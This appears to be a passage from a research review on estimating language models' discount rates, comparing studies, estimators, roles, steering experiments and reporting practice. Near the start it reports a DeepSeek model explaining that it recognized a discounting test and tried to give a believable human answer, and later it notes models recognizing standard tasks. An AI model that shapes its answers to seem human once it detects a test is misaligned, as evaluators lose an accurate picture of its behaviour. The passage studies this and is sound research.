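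The models' later explanations of their answers raise another doubt. A DeepSeek model switched at question 7 in one exchange, which implies a discount rate above 14,000% a year, and at question 5 in another, which implies a rate of about 1,600% to 4,700%. When asked why, it said it had recognized a test of discounting and tried to give a believable human answer. A model's account of its own answer is weak evidence about what caused it, but imitation is a plausible explanation here. If the model was imitating people, the switching point measures its prediction of a typical participant's choices.

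#### Choice surfaces with the wrong slope

*Sparks of Rationality* used ordinary pairs of dated rewards, with amounts from $6 to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. It then fitted a logistic regression to the share of later choices:

log-odds = b0 + bd × delay + bp × premium

The premium is the extra amount divided by the sooner reward. Noise makes the coefficients smaller, as it does in the ratio rule. The intercept b0 captures any fixed reluctance to wait.

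Although the study doesn't report discount rates, its equation contains one. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the premium at which the model is indifferent:

break-even premium = −b0/bp − (bd/bp) × delay

When the sooner reward is due today, a hyperbolic chooser needs a premium of k × delay to wait. The ratio −bd/bp therefore estimates k, and −b0/bp is a fixed premium for waiting at all.

This only makes sense if the break-even premium rises with the delay. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning, the premium fell as the delay grew, so its k would be negative. Most models gave irregular results, and Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. Its premium rose with the delay both with and without reasoning, although the two modes gave different break-even lines.

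The offers may be part of the problem. In one of the study's two sets of questions, the least generous offer is $7 in six weeks instead of $6 today, a return of 282% a year. Any model with a discount rate below that should accept every offer in the set, so its answers would contain no information about how it trades delay against reward. But this can't explain why a model would reject such offers or become more willing to wait as the delay grows. For models that do either, it is better to conclude that the answers don't support a discount rate.

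### The results side by side

The table puts the results on the yearly scale, using a one-year delay to convert k. It includes two earlier estimates for comparison.

| Study | Who chose | Rewards and delays | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | 16 models, choosing for a user | $100 now or up to $250, 1 month to 5 years | 3.9% to 12.1% |
| Andersen and colleagues | Danish adults | Dated payments in kroner | 25.2% |
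| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Language models | Under $100, up to about 6 months | About 58% to 157% |
| Goli and Singh | GPT-4, as a survey participant | Dollars, delays of 1 to 36 months | 119% |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Human controls | Under $100, up to about 6 months | 475% |
| Mazyaki and colleagues | 12 models in various roles | 13 to 20 cents, 3 weeks | Can't distinguish rates below 143% |
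| Ross and colleagues | 3 early models | Up to $1,000, 1 month to 50 years | Higher than the human subjects |
| *Sparks of Rationality* | Qwen, Llama and Olmo models | $6 to $85, up to 180 days | Not meaningful for most models |

In the study by Fish and colleagues, the least patient model's discount rate is about three times the most patient model's. The questionnaire results differ from the study's median by a factor of 10 to 27. Differences between models therefore seem too small to explain the disagreement, unless the questionnaire happened to include much less patient models.

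### How much the questions could explain

Fish et al. and Mazyaki et al. both tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fish et al. found a pooled rate of 6.9%, with a fairly high reliability of 0.87. Even the one-month rate was only 13.5%, so the model should have switched at question 2 every time in Mazyaki et al.'s study. Instead, its answers were scattered, and it discounted more when told to be future-oriented. Since both studies used the same model, the difference must come from the task.

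#### Amounts and delays

A small fixed cost of waiting is enough to produce very different rates. Suppose a chooser discounts at 5% a year and also wants an extra dollar for the trouble of waiting at all:

| Question | Break-even yearly rate |
|---|---|
| $100 now or more in 5 years | 5.2% |
| $100 now or more in 1 year | 6.0% |
| $100 now or more in 1 month | 18% |
| $25 now or more in 1 month | 68% |
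| 13 to 20 cents in 1 week or 20 cents in 4 weeks | Refuses every offer |

The chooser's preferences are the same in every row, but a researcher would report extreme impatience from the last question alone and a rate close to a bank's from the first alone. This example is simpler than any real model, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview's extra dollar at one month suggests the effect is about the right size.

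But a fixed cost of a dollar can't explain the whole gap, because the same chooser would score about 0.00025 on the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, or 9% a year, well below the values that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found.

#### Roles

The prompts also gave the models different roles. GPT-4's rate of 119% came from answering as a survey participant, while the newer models were asked to advise a user. Accepting a 6% return is ordinary financial advice, and an assistant might give it regardless of how it would answer as a participant. The change of role could therefore account for a large part of the drop to single digits in newer models.

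DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, the two models that Mazyaki and colleagues found responsive to future-oriented prompts, also chose to wait more readily when asked to play a finance minister and less readily when asked to imagine a national disaster. Whether the person lived in Iran, the United States or Europe made no difference to any model's choices. These results suggest that a role can change the answer, but because the list starts at 143% a year, they don't show how much a role would change a rate of 6%.

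Smaller changes to the person seem to affect the rates much less. When Fish and colleagues added names to the prompt, the choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the fitted rates. The one exception was again Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose continuous rate averaged 13.0% for names associated with women and 12.3% for those associated with men.

#### Estimators

When the answers are orderly, the choice of estimator matters less than the choice of questions. At a single delay, the 50% point, the best-fitting step and a maximum-likelihood fit of the ratio rule should all give nearly the same break-even rate.

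The step method and the ratio rule differ in how they combine delays. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the step method gives the one-month questions about 10% of the influence on the pooled rate and the five-year questions about 36%. The ratio rule would give the five-year questions about 95% if each delay had the same number of draws near break-even. Its estimate would therefore be close to the five-year rate of 9.4%, compared with the published pooled rate of 12.0%. This difference is noticeable but tiny compared with the gaps between studies.

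The choice of estimator matters much more when the answers are noisy or inconsistent. With such answers, the questionnaire score moves towards the middle of its scale, the step method gives a low reliability score, and the logistic surface can have the wrong slope. Readers can detect the problem from the low reliability score or the wrong slope, but not from the questionnaire score.

#### The human benchmark

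Ross and colleagues concluded that language models discount more steeply than people, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues concluded that they discount less steeply. The two studies used different models, different human comparison groups and different questions.

At a one-year delay, the questionnaire's human controls have a discount rate of 475%, about 19 times the 25.2% that Andersen and colleagues estimated for Danish adults. GPT-4's 119% and the questionnaire's rates for language models lie between the two. These models therefore look more patient than people when compared with the questionnaire's controls, and less patient when compared with the Danish adults.

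Danish adults are probably not 19 times as patient as the questionnaire's controls. The questionnaire uses small amounts, short delays and an immediate alternative, all of which tend to raise human discount rates. Converting its k to a one-year rate also assumes that the hyperbolic curve holds at twice the longest delay in the test. The same people can give very different rates at different delays, as in Thaler's study.

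The comparison within the questionnaire is fairer because the models and the people answered the same items, and it supports the claim that the models were more patient on that test. To extend the claim to larger sums or longer delays, researchers would need to ask both groups about them, with the models in the role of a participant.

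## What a fitted discount rate says about a model's preferences

Whether a fitted δ is right depends on what it is meant to describe. A discount rate of 7% a year would poorly predict how people answer the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, where the human controls had a rate of 475%, but it could still be a good basis for advising someone with an ordinary savings account.

### Four readings of the same number

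The most modest reading is that δ summarizes a model's answers to one set of questions. This reading requires evidence that the ratio rule fits those answers: similar slopes at every delay, stable results in both listing orders, and good predictions for held-out cells. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) point out in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* that a best-fitting discount factor is hard to interpret if exponential discounting describes the choices poorly. If the rule does fit, δ and μ together predict the share of later choices for similar offers, which may be all a researcher needs.

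Someone who uses a language model in place of survey participants reads δ as a prediction of how people would answer. Testing that prediction requires people's answers to the same questions at the same delays. A match on a well-known test is not enough, because Fish, Sosa and Murthy consider it almost certain that models' training data include many standard tests. A model could therefore reproduce published results and still fail to predict people's choices between new amounts.

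A bank that plans to offer its customers a chatbot would read δ as a policy for advising users. To judge that policy, the bank needs to see the model's advice on problems that customers bring, such as whether to pay off a loan early. The customers' circumstances should also vary, because a good adviser would not apply one rate to everybody. For example, a customer who pays 20% on a credit card and can have $1,000 now or $1,100 in a year would lose $100 by waiting, because the $1,000 would remove $1,200 of next year's debt. Waiting would suit a customer whose savings earn 4%.

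In the most ambitious interpretation, δ measures a disposition that would guide the model when it acts as an agent, for instance when it decides whether to repair a fault properly or patch it for today. Testing this requires tasks in which the model's early decisions change what it can do later. If the interpretation is correct, the δ estimated from the questionnaire should predict what the model does in those tasks. The researcher also has to rule out other causes of short-sighted behavior, such as a failure to plan ahead.

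A single model could accurately predict the choices of impatient people, recommend patience to its users, and apply a different discount rate in its own work. Good evidence that a fitted rate describes one of these behaviors therefore doesn't establish that it describes the others.

### Why choices over money need not reveal time preference

Economists have long objected to measuring patience with money. Suppose someone can borrow and save at 5% a year, and is offered either $1,000 now or $1,100 in a year. However impatient they are, they should choose the later payment, because they can borrow about $1,048 against it and spend that today. If the later payment is only $1,030, even a very patient person should take the $1,000, which would grow to $1,050 in the bank. Everyone switches at 5%, so the fitted δ is the bank's rate and doesn't measure the person's patience.

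The argument also holds if a person draws on savings or postpones a purchase instead of taking out a loan. In practice, borrowing costs more than saving earns. If savings earn 4% and loans cost 15%, the argument determines the choice for any offer that pays less than 4% or more than 15% for waiting, and time preference can affect only the choices in between.

*Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) concludes that experiments with money payments measure the rate of return people require on money. Interpreting that rate as time preference assumes that people spend each payment on the day it arrives, which only people who can't borrow or save, or who don't look ahead at all, would do. Offering consumption, such as one spoonful of ice cream now or two later, is a more direct test, but more than 60% of the 222 publications surveyed used money.

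But people don't follow the argument very closely. Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, tried to make the argument as easy as possible to act on. They recruited students with accounts at the same bank, made every payment by electronic transfer, and had the students divide up to $21 between two dates four weeks apart. The interest for waiting four weeks ranged from 0% to 28.5%.

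At a market rate of 5% a year, four weeks of interest comes to about 0.4%. A student who followed the market would take everything early at 0% and everything late at 0.8% or more. The average choices of the 118 students in the analysis lay between these extremes except at high rates, and even at 0% the students left some money for later. They also assigned 16 to 21 percentage points less income to the earlier date when the task was about paying money back instead of receiving it. Andreoni and colleagues found that only a modest fraction behaved as the market-rate argument predicts. Most seem to have treated each choice in isolation, which economists call narrow bracketing.

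A human δ estimated from money choices probably reflects some time preference, along with the effects of interest rates and framing. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributes.

### A chooser that neither waits nor spends

The dispute about people assumes that they have a preference about when to consume, although interest rates may obscure it. A language model consumes nothing and does not receive the tokens or dollars it chooses between, so its δ can hardly measure, even imperfectly, how it values its own spending over time.

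That leaves at least two explanations for a low rate. The model may apply the market-rate argument on the user's behalf, in which case a δ of 6% is roughly the return it assumes the user could earn elsewhere. Or it may reproduce patterns from text about how people choose or ought to choose. One could test the first explanation by varying the rate at which the user can borrow and save. If the explanation is right, the break-even rate should be near 2% when the prompt mentions a rate of 2%, and should rise to 12% when it mentions 12%. This test is harder than the control question in *EconEvals*, which specified the interest rate to follow, because here the model has to infer that the rate matters.

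It is also unclear what would count as a real incentive for a language model. In their paper on risk, Fish and colleagues ask whether testing a model is like an unpaid experiment, because the model doesn't need money, or like a paid one, because every conversation may be equally real to it. Paying the model would not settle this unless the payment changed something that affects its behavior.

One reply is that a stable pattern of choice matters whatever produced it. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) answer the title question of *What Do LLMs Want?* with "Nothing – at least not in the way humans do", but argue that models behave as if they had preferences and that economists can measure these in the usual ways. If a company lets a model approve maintenance work, and the model rejects every project that returns less than 100% a year, the company loses the same amount whether the pattern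 came from text about impatient people or from anything else.

This reply is convincing only if the pattern is stable, and the source of a pattern affects where it will hold. A model whose choices imply a 119% discount rate because it is imitating a survey participant may show a different rate once the task stops looking like a survey. The only way to find out is to give the same model different tasks.

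### Whether a measured preference carries over to other tasks

Even among people, measured discount rates only weakly predict other behavior. According to Cohen and colleagues, measures of time preference almost always explain less than 5% of the variation between people in behavior that involves waiting, a correlation below about 0.22. The measures may predict better between similar tasks. Andreoni and colleagues cite a study by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin that estimated people's discounting of rice, ice cream and money. The three estimates were correlated, but only the one for money predicted who would take up a financial commitment product.

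#### Searching for a job

In the Federal Reserve paper, Cook and colleagues estimated patience from a task that never asks about dated payments. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit b and one job offer a day. If it accepts, it earns that wage every day from then on. If it refuses, it collects the benefit and sees a new offer tomorrow. There is also a small chance each day that the worker dies. A patient worker holds out for a high wage, so the lowest wage the model accepts, w, reveals its daily discount factor β. At that wage, accepting and waiting are equally good, which gives

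β = (w − b) / (E[max(w′, w)] − b)

where w′ is tomorrow's offer and E is the average over possible offers. The table applies this to a benefit of 80 and offers with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, leaving out the risk of death:

| Discounting | Daily factor β | Lowest wage accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 0.9998 | 156 |
| 119% a year | 0.998 | 142 |
| 25% a day | 0.8 | 104 |
| 400% a day | 0.2 | 85 |

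The last two rows mark the range, 0.2 to 0.8 per period, in which Cook and colleagues found most of the average discount factors for their open-weight models. At a factor of 0.8 per day, a reward loses about four fifths of its value in a week, so converting these factors to yearly rates would give absurdly large numbers. The models seem more likely to have accepted decent offers too readily than to have discounted the future this steeply.

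The task also measures ordinary discount rates imprecisely. If the worker has a 1% chance of dying each day, choosers with discount rates of 7% and 119% a year would accept no less than about 131 and 130, respectively. The task could reveal a large mismatch with a questionnaire, but it could not confirm a δ of 7%.

Cook and colleagues allowed for noise by fitting a step function with separate error rates above and below the threshold, and they discarded cases with no sensible threshold. Gemma 3, the largest model in this task, almost always had a sensible threshold, while the smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted nearly every offer. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, which impatience can't explain, however strong it is.

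Where a discount factor could be estimated, the estimates were unstable. Their standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.3 within most combinations of model and prompt. Presenting the same problem as a job search rather than the sale of a financial asset raised the estimated factor by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. Phi 4's factor also fell by 0.21 when the unemployment benefit rose by one standard deviation, though a real discount factor should not depend on the wording or the size of the benefit.

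Part of the reason may be that language models recognize the problem. In early tests, many immediately identified it as the job-search model that the economist John McCall published in 1970. Their answers may then reflect both a preference and imperfect recall of the theory.

#### From questionnaires to games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested transfer directly, though for social and environmental preferences instead of patience. Three open models answered fifteen choice tests (ten established, five new) and played three games about how much to contribute to a shared fund or take from a shared resource. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to the test and game data, with weights for the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment.

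The models gave their own and their partner's payoffs about equal weight in the tests, but gave the partner's payoff almost no weight in the games. For all three models in all three games, the fits to the tests predicted lower earnings than the model obtained. Poor planning can't explain this difference, because the comparison used only the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for.

Fits from one game did better at predicting choices in another. In this part of the study, the models were told to follow particular priorities, such as caring only about the environment. A fit from another game didn't use those instructions, but it generally predicted choices as accurately as a perfect planner that did, and often more accurately. The advantage was less consistent for the games' overall outcomes. The study used only one description of each game, so it isn't known how much the results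 depend on the wording.

For δ, this suggests estimating patience in one task where the model acts and testing it in another, rather than relying on a questionnaire. The study also shows that this would be hard, because the same choice can have several causes. Its choice rule includes a discount factor for future rounds, a probability of looking only one step ahead, a habit of repeating the last action and a rate of random choices. A small contribution to the shared fund could result from steep discounting, a failure to consider later rounds or indifference to the partner.

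#### From lotteries to advice

Fish, Sosa and Murthy asked the same kind of question about risk. They gave 54 models psychological surveys, choices between gambles and guaranteed payments, and real dilemmas people had written about from their own lives, such as whether to retrain for a new career. They kept the 29 models that were competent and consistent enough to score. Another language model judged which of two pieces of advice was riskier.

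Models' survey answers predicted how risky their advice was, but their lottery choices did not. This is surprising because the survey questions are about activities like skydiving, which a chatbot can't do, while the lottery prompts were requests for advice about money. The connection with the surveys was modest. Each extra point on the seven-point survey scale went with a rise of 5 percentage points in the share of responses recommending the riskier option, and the 29 models' survey scores differed by at most 1.3 points.

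With small prizes, many models treated the lotteries as arithmetic problems and chose the higher expected value. Raising the prizes to at least $1,000 revealed differences between models, but those differences still didn't predict the advice. Claude Opus 5, for example, was among the more risk-tolerant models in the survey, yet in one lottery it preferred $30,000 for certain to a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average.

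Questions about dated payments are much more like the lotteries than the surveys, because they offer two sums of money and a capable model can turn them into an interest calculation. This gives reason to doubt that δ predicts how patient a model's advice will be, though the findings about risk may not apply to patience. Researchers could use the same design to test this by collecting dilemmas about waiting, scoring how patient each model's advice is, and checking whether models with a lower δ give more patient advice.

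### Evidence from inside models

If part of a network controls patience, changing it should change the answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for such a part in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model. They trained simple classifiers to detect a preference for the short or long term from each layer's activity, and traced which components contributed most to the answer. They also used activation patching, which copies activity from one prompt's run into another's, to see whether the answer changed. The methods all identified layers 17 to 35, about half of the network. An attention component in layer 24 stood out in all the methods except the classifiers.

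They then added a fixed pattern of activity, called a steering vector, to the model as it answered. At the best setting, in layer 22, this multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4. Steering in the opposite direction favored the short term, and stronger steering made the text worse. They call the evidence that steering can shift temporal preference "suggestive".

Steering can change the odds of choosing the later option without changing δ. Multiplying the odds by 3.4 adds 1.22 to the log-odds. For a chooser with a discount rate of 100% and a μ of 0.5, that addition would look like a fall in δ to 9% in questions with a 12-month delay, but only to 63% with a 36-month delay. If steering adds the same amount in every question, it acts like the intercept in the fitted model, which represents a general preference for the later option. A lower δ would instead raise the log-odds three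 times as much at 36 months as at 12. Repeating the dated-payment questions with the steering vector switched on would show which of these happens.

The location is not specific to patience either. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also read an unrelated quantity from many of the same layers, namely how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far. The model represents time horizons in some detail, but it often chose a reward that would arrive after its stated deadline.

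#### Steering risk and moving the discount rate

In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen found a direction in models' activity that ordered their lottery choices from cautious to risk-seeking. Pushing a model towards risk-seeking lowered its implied discount rate, and pushing it towards caution raised the rate. Among people, by contrast, those who are more cautious tend to have lower discount rates.

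Steering a model toward risk tolerance could lower its fitted discount rate in two ways without changing its time preference. The model may treat a delayed payment as uncertain to arrive, so a greater tolerance for risk makes waiting more acceptable. If so, stating that both payments are guaranteed should weaken the effect. Alternatively, steering may straighten the model's utility curve, which would lower the fitted rate even if the true rate stayed the same. Lotteries that pay on a single date, run with the same steering, would help distinguish these explanations.

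When Cook and colleagues steered models in the job-search task, a risk vector moved Phi 4's estimated patience over a wide range but had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength. They also built a vector from prompts about patience and found it about as effective as the risk vector. This again suggests that risk and patience are hard to separate, at least in that task.

#### What a causal effect establishes

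A successful intervention shows that the activity it changed can influence the answers, which a correlation cannot show. It does not show that the model normally relies on that activity to choose. Adding a vector can push the network into a state it rarely enters by itself, and the drop in text quality at high strengths suggests this may be happening. Copying activity from one ordinary run to another is better evidence of normal use, because the activity in both runs arises without intervention.

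An effect on the answers also doesn't identify what the direction represents. A vector that favors long-term answers could encode patience, tolerance of risk or only the vocabulary of strategy and planning. To support the reading of δ as a disposition, steering should lower the fitted rate by a similar amount at every delay, leave same-date choices unchanged, and make the model wait for better offers in a task like the job search. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave to future work the settings where the model acts as an agent.

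A failed intervention is also weak evidence, because Gemma 3's patience may be spread across many components, or the prompts used to build the vector may not have captured it.

### How to word the result

A careful report describes the model as choosing as if it discounted the rewards at rate δ. It names the model version, the role in the prompt, the currency, the range of delays and the answer format, since each of these can change the estimate. It also states whether the interval accounts for differences in wording or only for sampling noise. Words like "patient" are safe for comparing models that answered the same questions, but any other use of them needs evidence from other tasks.

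A report of μ should give the sampling temperature and describe how closely the choices followed the fitted values. "Uncertain" and "irrational" are poor descriptions of the model here, because sampling alone makes its answers vary.

Suppose an experimenter asks about token rewards 12 months apart in ten wordings and gets a δ of 100% and a μ of about 0.5. A sound sentence would be:

"In the role of a survey participant, the model chose between token rewards a year apart as if it discounted them at 100% a year (95% interval 78% to 124%, across ten wordings). The temperature was 1, and the noise parameter was about 0.5."

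An overstated sentence for the same result would be:

"The model cares half as much about next year as about today, and it is unsure of its own preferences."

The overstated version presents a required return on imaginary tokens as a general attitude to the future, and variation across sampled answers as self-doubt. It also omits the role, the delay and the sampling temperature, which readers would need to repeat the measurement.
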